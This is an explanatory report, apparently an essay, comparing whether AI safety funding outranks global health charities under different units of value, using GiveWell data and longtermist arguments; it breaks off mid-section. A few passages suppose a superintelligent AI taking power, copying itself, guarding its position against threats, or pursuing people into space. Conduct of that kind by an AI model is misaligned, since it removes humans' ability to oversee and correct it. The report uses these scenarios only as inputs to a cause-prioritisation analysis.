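# Does AI risk still rank above global health when the unit of value changes?

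## What is being compared, and when a change of unit can change a ranking

Cause prioritisation is the practice of ranking charitable causes by how much good a further dollar would do in each. Donors and researchers who practise it, many of them in the effective altruism movement, have long argued over whether global health or AI safety should rank higher. In global health, well-tested programmes prevent a child's death from malaria or another disease for a few thousand dollars. AI safety is technical research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could hold. Many of these donors put AI safety first, and the best-known argument for that order counts everyone who might ever live. Someone who counts only people alive today, or years of life, or happiness, may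 rank the two differently.

The comparison concerns marginal dollars, meaning the next dollar a donor gives to a cause, rather than the average dollar already spent there. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) explains the difference with a hypothetical example in which the Against Malaria Foundation can send bed nets to two places. The first $1 million, spent where malaria is worst, saves 200 lives at $5,000 each. A further $2 million, spent where there is less malaria to prevent, saves 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average over the whole $3 million is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000.

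### What each dollar buys

In this report, a dollar to global health means a dollar to charities of the kind GiveWell recommends, which serve as the global health benchmark. For its 2022 to 2024 grants to its four Top Charities, GiveWell estimates that the average cost per life saved was $3,500 for vitamin A supplements (Helen Keller Intl), $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine (Malaria Consortium), $4,500 for cash incentives for infant vaccination (New Incentives) and $5,500 for bed nets (Against Malaria Foundation), each rounded up to the nearest $500.

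GiveWell (2024) works through one such figure for malaria medicine in Nigeria. A donation of $3,000 pays for 2,189 monthly courses at $1.37 each, enough to cover 498 children through a malaria season of four or five months. Without the medicine, about 4.1 children in the protected population would die of malaria each year, about 2.9 of them during the season. The protected population includes older, untreated children because treating the youngest also slows transmission. Based on academic studies, GiveWell expects the medicine to prevent 46 percent of the seasonal deaths, or 1.3 deaths. It then lowers this estimate to one death because other funders will move some of their money elsewhere in response to the donation.

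Several of those steps involve guesswork, but researchers have measured the important ones. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* rates the evidence of impact as exceptionally strong for three of the four programmes and very strong for the fourth, vitamin A supplementation.

Nothing like this exists for AI safety. A dollar there buys a tiny change in the probability of an event that has never happened, and nobody can measure that change in a trial. The risk reduction per billion is the number of basis points of catastrophe probability that a further $1 billion removes (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or a probability of 0.0001). This figure is always an absolute reduction. Cutting a 10 percent risk by 1 percent of its value removes 10 basis points, while cutting it by one percentage point removes 100, and writers do not always make clear which they mean. The estimate must also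 subtract any risk the spending adds. Rethink Priorities, a research group that in 2023 released a cost-effectiveness model covering several causes, gives AI projects a nontrivial chance of raising the risk they set out to lower.

### Why cents rank causes the same way as dollars

Suppose a donor values the results of one grant at $40 and of another at $10. In cents, the scores are 4,000 and 1,000, and the better grant is still four times as good, because multiplying both scores by the same positive number doesn't change their ratio. The same is true of a funder's private currency. In *Giving Tuesday*, the blogger Zvi (2026) reprints a passage from Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy. The grantmaker's global health and wellbeing teams want CG$1,000 of benefit for every US dollar they spend. If it cut the value of a CG$ to a tenth and raised the bar to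 CG$10,000 per dollar, the same grants would pass.

A change of unit can reorder two causes only if it multiplies their scores by different numbers. For AI safety and global health, it can affect the ranking only by changing how many charity-saved lives one averted catastrophe is worth.

The algebra is short. Let *n* be the number of lives that $1 billion saves through global health, *L* the value of one such life in the chosen unit, *C* the value of averting one catastrophe in the same unit, and *r* the probability of catastrophe that $1 billion of AI work removes. The global health billion is then worth *nL* and the AI billion *rC*. They tie when *r* = *nL* / *C*, or in words:

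**break-even risk reduction = (benefit of $1 billion in global health) ÷ (benefit of averting one catastrophe)**

Rescaling multiplies *L* and *C* by the same factor, so it doesn't change the break-even. The break-even depends on their ratio, *C* / *L*, which is the exchange rate, and falls as that ratio rises. AI work ranks above global health in a given unit only if it removes more risk per billion than the break-even. The formula values a small chance of a huge benefit at its expected value, so a donor who dislikes long odds would want AI work to exceed the break-even by some margin.

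### The units, and the judgements inside them

A unit of value determines how much one outcome is worth relative to another by specifying who counts and how much they lose by dying. The six units below are the ones that matter for this comparison.

| Unit | What it counts | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Present lives | Deaths averted among people alive now | An infant's death and a ninety-year-old's weigh the same |
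| Remaining life-years | Years that people alive now would otherwise lose | Death is as bad as the number of years it takes away |
| DALYs and QALYs (disability- and quality-adjusted life-years) | Life-years adjusted for illness or disability; one DALY averted or one QALY gained is roughly one healthy year | A year in poor health is worth less than a healthy one |
| WELLBYs (wellbeing-adjusted life-years) | Points of life satisfaction on a 0–10 scale; one WELLBY is one point, for one person, for one year | What people report about their satisfaction measures how well their lives go |
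| The next few generations | Lives or life-years of people alive now and of their nearer descendants | People not yet born count, up to some cut-off |
| Share of future value | The fraction of all value the future could hold that an outcome saves or loses | Present deaths matter mainly through their effect on the whole future |

Some changes of unit in this table are close to simple rescaling. Switching from life-years to DALYs changes the exchange rate only to the extent that the children the charities save would have been healthier or sicker than people in general. WELLBYs require more care because scoring a death requires a neutral point, the level of life satisfaction at which continued life is neither good nor bad for the person. For illustration, suppose average life satisfaction is 5.5 worldwide and 4 where the charities work. If the neutral point is 0, a year of life is worth 5.5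 WELLBYs to the average person and 4 to the person saved, a ratio of about 1.4. If it is 3, the values fall to 2.5 and 1, and the ratio rises to 2.5. Raising the neutral point changes the ratio because it subtracts the same amount from both values, whereas rescaling multiplies both by the same factor.

The name of a unit can also leave out the choice that affects the result most. Rethink Priorities reports every cause in its model in a single unit, the equivalent of DALYs averted per $1,000. By default the model counts the human life-years that risk reduction protects over the next thousand years, and users can extend that period as far as they like. Holding the population at today's level for a thousand years gives 8.2 trillion life-years, which is 25 times the 328 billion for people now alive if they have 40 years left each, though the unit has the same name in both cases. Rethink Priorities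 found that over longer spans the result depended mostly on how long humanity's successors last and how fast they spread through space, and little on the value it put on individual lives.

Two positions in ethics give different answers to the question of who counts. On the total view, the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing, no matter who enjoys it or when. The loss from extinction is then the deaths of everyone alive plus all the good lives that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for particular people, so adding happy people is not in itself a gain, and the people whom extinction prevents from being born have lost nothing. A donor with a person-affecting view can reasonably count only present lives, or the remaining years and wellbeing of people alive now, but a donor with the total view who does the same leaves out future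 people's wellbeing, which is most of what they say they care about.

Comparisons within global health also depend on moral weights. GiveWell must decide how much extra income is as valuable as saving a life, and *How Much Money Saves A Life?* rightly points out that GiveWell's staff have no special expertise in that question. A donor who disagrees with their weights can copy GiveWell's spreadsheet and enter different ones.

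### A running example

Four inputs are enough to apply the formula to present lives and life-years: $5,000 per life saved, 60 years gained per life saved, 8.2 billion people, and about 40 years left per person. All four are round numbers, and each is worth checking.

The $5,000 figure is towards the high end of GiveWell's range of $3,500 to $5,500. It is also close to the average from the latest totals. GiveWell directed $427 million in the twelve months to January 2026 and expects the programmes to save about 86,000 lives, or just under $5,000 each (GiveWell 2026). That match is partly a coincidence, because the 86,000 covers only grants whose main aims included reducing mortality, while the $427 million covers all grants. The life-saving grants alone must have cost less per life. The Top Charities also make up less of the total, receiving 29 percent of the money against about three quarters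 a year earlier, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*. The cost appears slightly lower over a longer period. GiveWell credits more than $1.45 billion of giving to its current Top Charities between 2009 and 2024 with saving about 340,000 lives, or roughly $4,300 each.

It is harder to estimate what a *further* billion would buy. GiveWell expects its grantmaking for 2026 to approach or exceed $1 billion, more than double the 2025 figure. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid 2026) puts Coefficient Giving's commitments to those recommendations at $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028. The next billion would therefore add to a budget that is already growing fast. GiveWell fills the most cost-effective gaps first, and it warns that results per dollar may fall quickly if its funding rises quickly. A cost of $10,000 per life for that billion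 would not be very surprising. However, counting only lives leaves out other benefits that GiveWell models. For malaria medicine in Nigeria, GiveWell attributes 20 to 35 percent of the total benefit to higher earnings later in life.

The 60-year gain is plausible but perhaps a little generous. GlobeChart's *World Population & Demographics*, a secondary compilation of UN data, gives a life expectancy at birth of 62.8 years in sub-Saharan Africa, and most of the children these programmes save are under five. An older, more pessimistic passage, quoted by a commenter in the 2021 discussion *On GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life*, gave a child saved at the age of five about an even chance of reaching 60. If the true gain is 50 years, the life-year benefit of global health shrinks by a sixth. The 40 years left to everyone else are consistent with GlobeChart's world life expectancy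 of 73.3 years and a median age a little over 30.

Population is the least troublesome input, because the choice among recent figures changes the result by about one percent. The UN (2024) counted 8.2 billion people in 2024. For July 2026, Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives 8.30 billion, based on the UN's projections, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion.

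In present lives, $1 billion of bed nets and malaria medicine at $5,000 per life saves 200,000 people, while averting a catastrophe that would kill everyone saves 8.2 billion. The ratio is 0.000024, or about **0.24 basis points per billion dollars**. A billion dollars of AI work therefore matches the same spending on bed nets and malaria medicine if it has a one in 41,000 chance of making the difference between catastrophe and survival. The break-even is 0.35 basis points at $3,500 per life and 0.12 at $10,000.

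Those figures assume that the catastrophe kills everyone alive, and soon. The definition of an existential catastrophe requires neither, since humanity could permanently lose control of its future with most people still living. A count of present lives would then show little or no loss. If only half of the catastrophes that AI work averts would have killed everyone, and the rest no one, the break-even doubles to about 0.49 basis points. If only one in ten would have killed everyone, it rises to 2.4 basis points.

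A single uncertain input can thus move the answer by a factor of ten, so small leads deserve little weight. Two causes are *close* if their scores are within a factor of ten of each other. Beyond that, one has a *clear lead*. A *reversal* is any result that puts global health first, however narrowly, so its size has to be stated too. The band for close scores is this wide because even GiveWell, which has trials and mortality surveys to draw on, describes its own estimates as "often highly uncertain" and does not trust its models to separate programmes that differ by a few hundred dollars per life. Estimates for AI multiply several guesses with far less evidence behind them, and three guesses that are each off by a factor of a little over two, all in the same direction, produce a tenfold error. For present lives, the factor of ten puts the threshold for a clear AI lead at 2.4 basis points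 per billion and for a clear global health lead at 0.024.

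## The view that AI risk leads by orders of magnitude because the whole future counts

The break-even of 0.24 basis points per billion counts only the 8.2 billion people whom an AI catastrophe would kill. A donor who holds the total view must also count every future life that extinction would prevent. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He put the number of stars at 10¹³ (a one followed by thirteen zeros). With ten billion people around each star, 10²³ people could live at the same time, and every second of delay in settling the supercluster would prevent more than ten trillion lives. If computers powered by the stars could run conscious minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

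Bostrom concluded from those numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technology, though they might seem to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could cause or prevent lasts for years or decades, so settling them late would lose only a tiny fraction of the value lost by never settling them. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The argument depends on future lives being good, and on each adding value regardless of how many others there are or when they occur. Bostrom thought it would still hold if the conditions on number and timing were relaxed somewhat.

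Unlike Bostrom, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) asked what a dollar buys. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, they used bed nets as the comparison.

### From the size of the future to a break-even

Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which Greaves and MacAskill say begins in about a hundred years. To defend this view, they need a way to spend money that does far more good after that date than the best near-term charities do before it. Their rough upper limit on near-term good is distributing bed nets, which saves one life per $4,000 spent, or 0.025 lives per $100.

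Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of many decisions fade, so that in a thousand years nobody could tell whether a given grant had happened. They make an exception for decisions that change the chance of the world entering a particular "persistent state", a condition it tends to stay in for a very long time. Extinction is the clearest case, since humanity won't evolve again. Rule by a superintelligent AI might be another, because such a system could copy itself, never age and watch for any threat to its position. If money can change the odds of reaching a good persistent state rather than a bad one, that effect doesn't fade.

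The next step is to estimate the expected number of future lives. A civilisation that stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives in each century, has 10¹⁴ lives ahead of it. One that settles the solar system has 10²⁷, and one that fills the Milky Way has 10³⁶, or 10⁴⁵ if digital minds are possible. Because these numbers are so far apart, the largest scenario that a person takes at all seriously supplies nearly all of the expected total. For example, a 0.01 percent chance of filling the Milky Way contributes 10³² lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate. They also repeat the calculation with a low estimate of 10¹⁸, which requires only a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system, and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which assumes no settlement beyond Earth.

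Greaves and MacAskill's AI example multiplies two guesses. Surveys of experts tended to put the probability of existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1 to 10 percent, but they use 0.1 percent over the coming century to be conservative. They then estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1 percent of that risk. Multiplying the two gives an absolute reduction of 0.001 percentage points, or 0.1 basis points, per $1 billion. Each $100 would then do as much good as saving a trillion lives on their main estimate of the number of future lives, a million on the low one and 100 on the restricted one.

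The running example, with 200,000 lives saved per billion dollars of global health spending, gives the break-evens below.

| Expected future lives | Break-even (basis points per billion) | How far below 0.24 | AI's lead at 0.1 basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 0.00002 | 12,000 times | 5,000 times |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | 0.000000002 | 120 million times | 50 million times |
| 10²⁴ (main) | 0.000000000000002 | 120 trillion times | 50 trillion times |

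If only present lives count, 0.1 basis points falls short of the break-even, and global health would come out ahead by a factor of 2.4. AI risk's entire lead in the last column therefore comes from people who don't exist yet.

AI is the only option for new spending quantified by Greaves and MacAskill that beats bed nets on all three of their estimates. By their figures, NASA's Spaceguard Survey, a search for asteroids that began in 1996, also beat bed nets on all three, with 0.05 lives saved per $100 on the restricted estimate, but it has already found most of the large asteroids. Further searching would save 300,000 lives per $100 on the main estimate but only 0.00003 on the restricted one. Pandemic preparedness would save 200 million on the main estimate and 0.02 on the restricted one, where it is slightly worse than bed nets. The asteroid figures are based on sky surveys with known costs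 and the pandemic figures on published risk estimates, but Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI. On the restricted estimate, which assumes the smallest future, the case for new longtermist spending therefore depends on the option with the weakest evidence. The calculations here keep Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that a billion dollars removes 0.1 basis points of risk, which is disputed and discussed later, so that only the future changes.

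An AI catastrophe might not reduce the number of future beings, because an AI that took power might settle the stars and fill them with minds it created. Greaves and MacAskill count only catastrophes at least as bad as extinction. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but it means the 0.1 percent has to exclude any AI takeover that ends in a worse but still valuable civilisation.

### If the danger never passes

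Reducing risk today leads to a million-year future only if humanity also survives the risks that come later. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, asks how much reducing risk is worth if the danger that worries longtermists today never goes away. He starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord and works in centuries. The steps below are the same but use years.

Let *v* be the value of one year of the world as it is now, and *r* the probability that humanity dies out in any given year, and suppose that neither ever changes. Humanity gets through the first year with probability 1 − *r*, through the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum over all years:

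**V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r**

For a small *r*, this is almost exactly *v*/*r*. If someone removes this year's risk completely and leaves every later year's risk unchanged, each term in the sum loses one factor of (1 − *r*), so the total rises to exactly *v*/*r*. The gain is *v*/*r* − *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*. Removing a year's extinction risk is therefore worth one extra year of the world, because the people who survive this year face the same danger next year.

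In life-years, *v* is 8.2 billion. Spending $1 billion on global health saves 200,000 people, who each gain 60 years, for a total of 12 million life-years. AI work therefore breaks even if $1 billion removes about 0.15 percent of a single year's total extinction risk, which is still a low bar, but not an astronomically low one.

How low it is in absolute terms depends on *r*. Thorstad's example of a pessimistic estimate is a 20 percent risk per century, or about 0.22 percent a year. At that rate humanity can expect to last about 450 more years, and the future contains 3.7 trillion life-years. People alive now have 328 billion life-years left, so counting everyone who will ever live multiplies the stakes by only eleven. The break-even is 0.033 basis points per billion, so at 0.1 basis points per billion AI leads by a factor of three, which counts as close by the standard set earlier.

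This result runs against the usual argument for this work, which stresses how high the risk is. If *r* doubles, removing a given fraction of it averts twice as much extinction risk but saves a future half as long, so the value stays the same. If $1 billion instead removes a fixed number of basis points, a higher *r* makes that spending less valuable. If the 0.1 percent per century in Greaves and MacAskill's AI example were the only extinction risk and never changed, humanity could expect about 100,000 more years, and AI would lead by a factor of about 680. Their low figure is a conservative estimate of how much risk there is to remove, but also using it to calculate how long humanity will last favors AI work, because a lower risk means a longer future to save.

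Thorstad tries several ways to strengthen the argument before he drops the assumption that risk stays constant. Later centuries might be worth more because more people live in them, and live better. If value grows in proportion to time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century when risk is 20 percent per century, and 50 times as much when it is 0.2 percent. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century at the higher risk and nearly 50,000 times as much at the lower one. Growth therefore strengthens the argument a great deal, but mostly for people who think the risk is already low. Thorstad also considers an action that cuts risk by a tenth in every century from now on, which at 20 percent is worth five-ninths of the present century. He doubts that institutions founded today will still protect anyone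 in millions of years.

### Whether risk will fall

Most longtermists who think the risk is high expect it to fall. They hold what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. On this view, technology has given humanity the means to destroy itself before it has learned to control them, but if humanity survives the next few centuries, the risk will drop to a very low level. Averting a catastrophe now would then let humanity reach the long safe period afterwards, not just a few more dangerous centuries.

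Counting the whole future restores AI risk's lead only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. At a 20 percent risk per century (about 0.22 percent a year), humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving one century, a one in three chance of surviving five and about a one in nine chance of surviving ten. After the dangerous period, the expected length of the future in years is roughly one divided by the new yearly risk. A fall from 0.22 percent a year to 0.1 percent would only about double the expected future.

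*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for Rethink Priorities, considers an intermediate case in which the yearly risk is 0.22 percent for a hundred years and 0.01 percent after that, and the world ends after 10,000 years at the latest. The future is then worth 5,117 years of the present world, compared with about 450 under constant risk. Halving the risk for the next five years adds 28.6 such years. In the running example's units, 0.1 basis points of risk reduction would be worth 420 million life-years, and AI's lead over global health would rise from 3 times to 35 times, which is a clear lead but still far below even the 5,000 times in the restricted estimate.

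Muñoz Morán also varies how the value of the world changes over time, and this matters more than the risk path does. The table converts some of his results into life-years at today's population. Each entry is the value of removing 0.01 percent of the existing risk for five years. At a yearly risk of 0.22 percent, this relative cut comes to about 0.01 basis points in absolute terms. For comparison, spending the billion on global health is worth 12 million life-years.

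| Path of risk | Value per year stays constant | Value grows in proportion to time | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.1 million | 22 million | 2.8 billion |
| Time of perils | 73 million | 7.5 billion | 450 trillion |
| Two dangerous periods | 60 million | 6.0 billion | 360 trillion |
| Decaying exponentially | 4.3 million | 26 million | 4.6 billion |

Cubic growth models settlers spreading outwards through space, since the volume they reach grows with the cube of the distance. In the time of perils row, moving from constant value to cubic growth multiplies the result by about six million. Moving from constant risk to a time of perils, with value constant, multiplies it by 18. An astronomical lead needs both a safe future and an enormous one. A donor who accepts that risk will fall but expects humanity to stay on Earth at roughly its present size would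 find AI risk ahead by a factor in the tens.

A second dangerous period, such as one caused by a later technology as threatening as AI, reduces the value by only about a fifth. An endless series of such periods amounts to constant risk and eliminates nearly all of the value. The disagreement is therefore more about whether dangerous periods ever stop occurring than about whether AI is the last great danger.

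Thorstad thinks the evidence that the perils will end is poor, and he calls the time of perils a questionable empirical assumption. The burden of proof seems to fall on those who rely on it, because they are predicting a level of risk that no technological civilisation has yet shown it can maintain. One argument for it is Leopold Aschenbrenner's model of growth and risk, in which safety improves as the economy develops. A commenter in the discussion *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspects that this result depends mostly on two assumptions: that safety research cuts risk exponentially, and that it does so fast. *Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall, 2024), a critique of Thorstad, starts from the suspicion that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer". Settling space would protect humanity from an asteroid and probably from a pandemic,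 since no single disaster of either kind would reach every settlement. It would help less against a hostile AI that could follow people there.

Advanced AI may itself be the better candidate for ending the time of perils. Greaves and MacAskill worry that a ruler with a superintelligent AI could monitor all of society and hold power for as long as civilisation lasts. An AI with those powers and decent aims could also stop anyone from building a doomsday virus. If that is right, risk could fall soon after the technology arrives, and work on AI safety would affect both whether humanity survives the transition and what kind of order follows it. This makes a temporary period of high risk more plausible for AI than for nuclear weapons, which offer no way to end the danger they create. However, the argument depends on the assumed abilities of a system that nobody has yet observed.

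A defender can also reply that the future doesn't have to be certain to count. If there is even a 1 percent chance that risk falls and a vast future follows, expected value counts that future at 1 percent of its size. With a future of 10¹⁴ lives, this cuts AI's lead in the restricted case from 5,000 times to about 50 times. With 10¹⁸ lives, the lead is still 500,000 times. The reply works well for the larger futures but is unreliable for the one that stays on Earth, so a donor who relies on it is betting on space settlement or digital minds. Whether such large but unlikely stakes should settle the choice is a question for later.

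### Whether saving a life today also changes the far future

The comparison so far counts long-run effects for AI risk but not for bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill count only the near-term effects of bed nets and say openly that they leave out the long-run ones. They think it possible, though unlikely, that bed nets are also the best way to improve the far future.

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, the economists Alexandrie and Eden (2023) grant the total view and an enormous future, but question the belief that population always recovers from anything short of extinction. If it does, a disaster that kills half of humanity is a temporary setback, and a life saved today has no effect on the distant future. Otherwise, both have permanent effects.

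One way to compare risks is to divide the share of future lives an event destroys by the share of present lives it destroys. If governments care only about present lives, and spend on each risk until another dollar would protect those lives equally well on any of them, then a donor who cares about all generations should back the risk with the highest ratio. Extinction destroys all present and future lives, so its ratio is one. It is the best target only if smaller disasters have ratios below one, which depends on how many children the survivors have.

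Economists have several models of that choice, and they disagree:

- In a **Malthusian model**, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster each survivor has more land and income, families have more children, and the population climbs back to its old level.
- In a **social model**, norms about family size determine births. The survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, and a population that has halved stays at half of what it would have been.
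- In the **Barro-Becker model**, which economists commonly use for modern fertility, parents weigh children against other uses of their time and money. A shortage of workers raises wages, which makes children more affordable but also makes the time spent on them more costly. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, population partly recovers from a loss of less than 13 percent, and a larger loss gets worse over time.

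A firmer result covers disasters that destroy people and capital in the same proportion. If a war kills half the population and wrecks half the factories, the survivors have as much capital each as before and earn the same wages. In economic models of fertility, they have no reason to change the size of their families, so the population stays at half its former size. Alexandrie adds in a later summary that even the Malthusian model predicts no recovery if the disaster also destroys natural resources in the same proportion.

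Alexandrie and Eden use the same logic in reverse to design a charity. World income is about $12,000 per person, and about a third of it, $4,000, goes to the owners of capital. At a gross return of 10 percent, that implies $40,000 of capital per person. Saving a life with bed nets for $5,000 and giving the survivor $40,000 of new capital leaves capital per person unchanged, so in the model the extra person makes the population proportionally larger for ever. A hundred dollars spent this way saves 0.0022 lives. Dividing that by the world population of 8 billion and multiplying by Greaves and MacAskill's 10²⁴ future lives gives 2.75 × 10¹¹ additional lives.

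They find this is about a thousand times higher than Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemics. The relevant comparison here is with the AI figure of 10¹² lives per $100, and AI still leads, but by less than a factor of four. The size of the future doesn't change this, because both kinds of spending now buy a share of whatever the future holds. A billion dollars spent on the package buys about 0.027 basis points of the future, against 0.1 for AI. If bed nets alone had the same permanent effect, as the social model might suggest, a billion dollars spent on global health would be worth 200,000 lives out of 8.2 billion, or 0.24 basis points of the whole future. The present-lives break-even would then return, and global health would lead by a factor of 2.4.

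This works only if the extra people have children, and those children have children, for as long as civilisation lasts. Alexandrie and Eden point out that their calculation needs the Barro-Becker model to hold indefinitely, even if technology transforms reproduction, and they warn against taking the result literally. GiveWell's charities also don't offer this package. Eight-ninths of its cost is a transfer of capital, and the money has to come out of other people's consumption.

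Defenders of the astronomical lead can point to how Greaves and MacAskill reach 10²⁴, which is a better answer than general doubt about models. Their scenarios multiply the duration of civilisation by its carrying capacity, meaning how many people the available planets and energy can support. A population that fills its carrying capacity is Malthusian, so if humanity fills the galaxy to its limits, it will reach the same size whether it started from 8.2 billion people or 200,000 more. Alexandrie and Eden concede that the case for putting extinction first is stronger in such futures. Multiplying 10²⁴ by a permanent proportional gain therefore combines two assumptions about the future that don't fit together well.

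The social model has its own problem when the lives saved are those of small children. If parents aim for a certain number of surviving children, some who lose a child will have another, and some whose child survives will have one fewer. The lasting effect on population is then smaller than the number of lives saved, possibly much smaller. A different objection appears in a forum summary of the chapter's 2025 version, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* A dollar of pandemic preparedness reduces mild and terminal pandemics together, so nobody can really buy protection against only one size of disaster. This makes the comparison between risks less certain in both directions, but it doesn't affect the point about bed nets.

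Even so, a very small expected effect on later populations is enough to matter. If a donor thinks there is a 1 percent chance that bed nets raise population permanently and in proportion, and that the future would be equally large whether or not they do, the global health billion is worth 0.0024 basis points of the whole future in expectation. At 0.1 basis points, the AI billion is then worth about 40 times as much, no matter how many galaxies humanity settles. Defenders use the same reasoning about small probabilities for the time of perils. They can reply that resources limit population in the largest futures, so the 1 percent belongs almost entirely to small futures. That seems right for a civilisation of digital minds, which can copy themselves, but it is much less obvious for a million years on Earth.

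### What a hundredfold lead requires

The conditions for keeping the lead above 100 depend on the risk reduction per billion, as the lead itself does. The middle column below gives the expected length of the future needed to keep AI work that far ahead if saving lives has no lasting effect on population. The last column assumes a future of unlimited size and gives the largest share of the initial population gain from bed nets that can last throughout that future, averaged over the donor's uncertainty, while the lead stays above 100.

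| Risk reduction per billion | Expected future needed, at today's population | Lasting share of the population gain must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 basis points | 150,000 years | 0.04 percent |
| 0.1 basis points | 15,000 years | 0.4 percent |
| 1 basis point | 1,500 years | 4 percent |

At 0.1 basis points, the future needs to last 15,000 years, far less than Bostrom's billions. If humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving one dangerous century, the yearly risk afterwards has to fall to about 1 in 18,000 to reach an expected 15,000 years. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate, based on how long *Homo sapiens* has already lasted, that humanity would have an expected 87,000 years or more if it faced only natural risks. Returning to that level of risk would therefore be enough, even if no one left Earth. A larger population would shorten the time needed, but AI risk would lose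 its lead if future lives were bad on average.

The limit on lasting population effects is harder to meet. A life saved today can have some descendants without removing AI's hundredfold lead. In the restricted case, with 10¹⁴ lives to come, each life saved would have to lead to about fifty lives, counting itself, before AI's advantage fell from 5,000 to 100. But if the population gain lasts as long as civilisation does, even at half a percent of its original size, AI's lead falls below a hundredfold however large the future is.

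This view also depends on humanity having a long future if it avoids an AI catastrophe. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that averting extinction might mostly lead to worlds only slightly better than extinct ones, such as a crippled civilisation that fails a little later. If only one in ten averted catastrophes leads to the long future, and the other nine lead to almost nothing, that future has to last 150,000 years at today's population. It is then no longer clear that a return to the natural risk level would be enough.

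## The view that AI risk comes first even if only people alive today count

Some people who put AI safety first think their case doesn't depend on a long future. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) complained that effective altruists kept introducing the subject through the moral claims of people in the year 30,000, when unaligned AI might kill their listeners. His complaint was mainly about persuasion, but he also thought that donors who care about the far future and donors who think carefully about the next hundred years would nearly always fund the same things. The exceptions he could think of were slow, compounding projects, such as raising economic growth by 0.01 percent a year, and he rarely saw longtermists working on those.

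Neel Nanda (2022) made a similar case in *Post 45*. He worked full-time on AI safety but was highly skeptical of total utilitarianism, had some sympathy for person-affecting views and did not really identify as a longtermist. He thought most of what effective altruists conclude is justified if AI has at least a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and biological threats have at least a 0.1 percent chance. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* also says that reducing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas".

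In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Linch Zhang compared work on catastrophic risks with near-term global health. Zhang was very uncertain, but the best guess was that work on catastrophic risks probably does more good in expectation, even for a donor who cares only about people now alive. The estimated margin was a factor of 10 to 100, small enough that new evidence could easily reverse the order. Zhang added that such a donor should spend on preventing disasters and comparatively little on recovery from extreme ones, presumably because rebuilding civilisation mostly benefits people not yet born.

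### Alexander's sum

Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives if there are 7 billion people to save, and that saving 7,000 lives through GiveWell-style charities costs about $30 million. One in a million is 0.01 basis points, so AI work breaks even with those charities if it removes 0.33 basis points of risk per billion dollars. With the running example's inputs, the cost rises to $41 million and the break-even falls to 0.24 basis points.

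He then set the calculation aside, because nobody can reliably work out probabilities that low and because a donor with $30 million could "probably do much better" than one in a million. The ranking depends on the second reason. He gave no estimate to support it, though others later did, including the forecaster Eli Lifland. At Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 0.1 basis points per billion dollars, $30 million buys only a one-in-3.3-million chance, less than a third of what Alexander needs. And if probabilities that low can't be worked out reliably, it is also hard to be very sure that $30 million would do better than one in a million.

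Nanda's 1 percent leaves a similar gap, since it gives the size of the risk but not how much of it money can remove. If the risk is 1 percent, a billion dollars has to remove 0.24 percent of the risk to match bed nets. At Nanda's own estimate of 10 to 20 percent, it has to remove only 0.012 to 0.024 percent of the risk. Those targets may be easy to reach with a billion dollars, but that depends on the state of AI research and policy. Nanda himself listed global poverty among the causes that a reasonable person might consider a bigger problem than AI risk.

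In a reply to Alexander, MacAskill agreed that catastrophic risks are enormously important even over the next 20 years, but he doubted that donors who count only present lives and donors who also count future lives agree on what to do. He called any such agreement "very fragile", because it could end as more money flowed into the field or as the evidence changed. For example, if extra funding used up the best opportunities and the risk reduction per billion spent fell from 1 basis point to 0.1, a donor who counts only present lives should switch from AI to global health. A donor who also counts future lives, expects 10¹⁴ of them, and thinks saving a life today has no lasting effect on population would still find AI 5,000 times as cost-effective.

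### What a government would pay to avoid the risk

Economists have tried to make the case from the interests of present people alone, with the methods governments use to set safety rules. These methods rely on the *value of a statistical life*, which is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one fewer expected death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate this value. Researchers can ask people what they would pay, or they can observe what people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra they earn for dangerous work.

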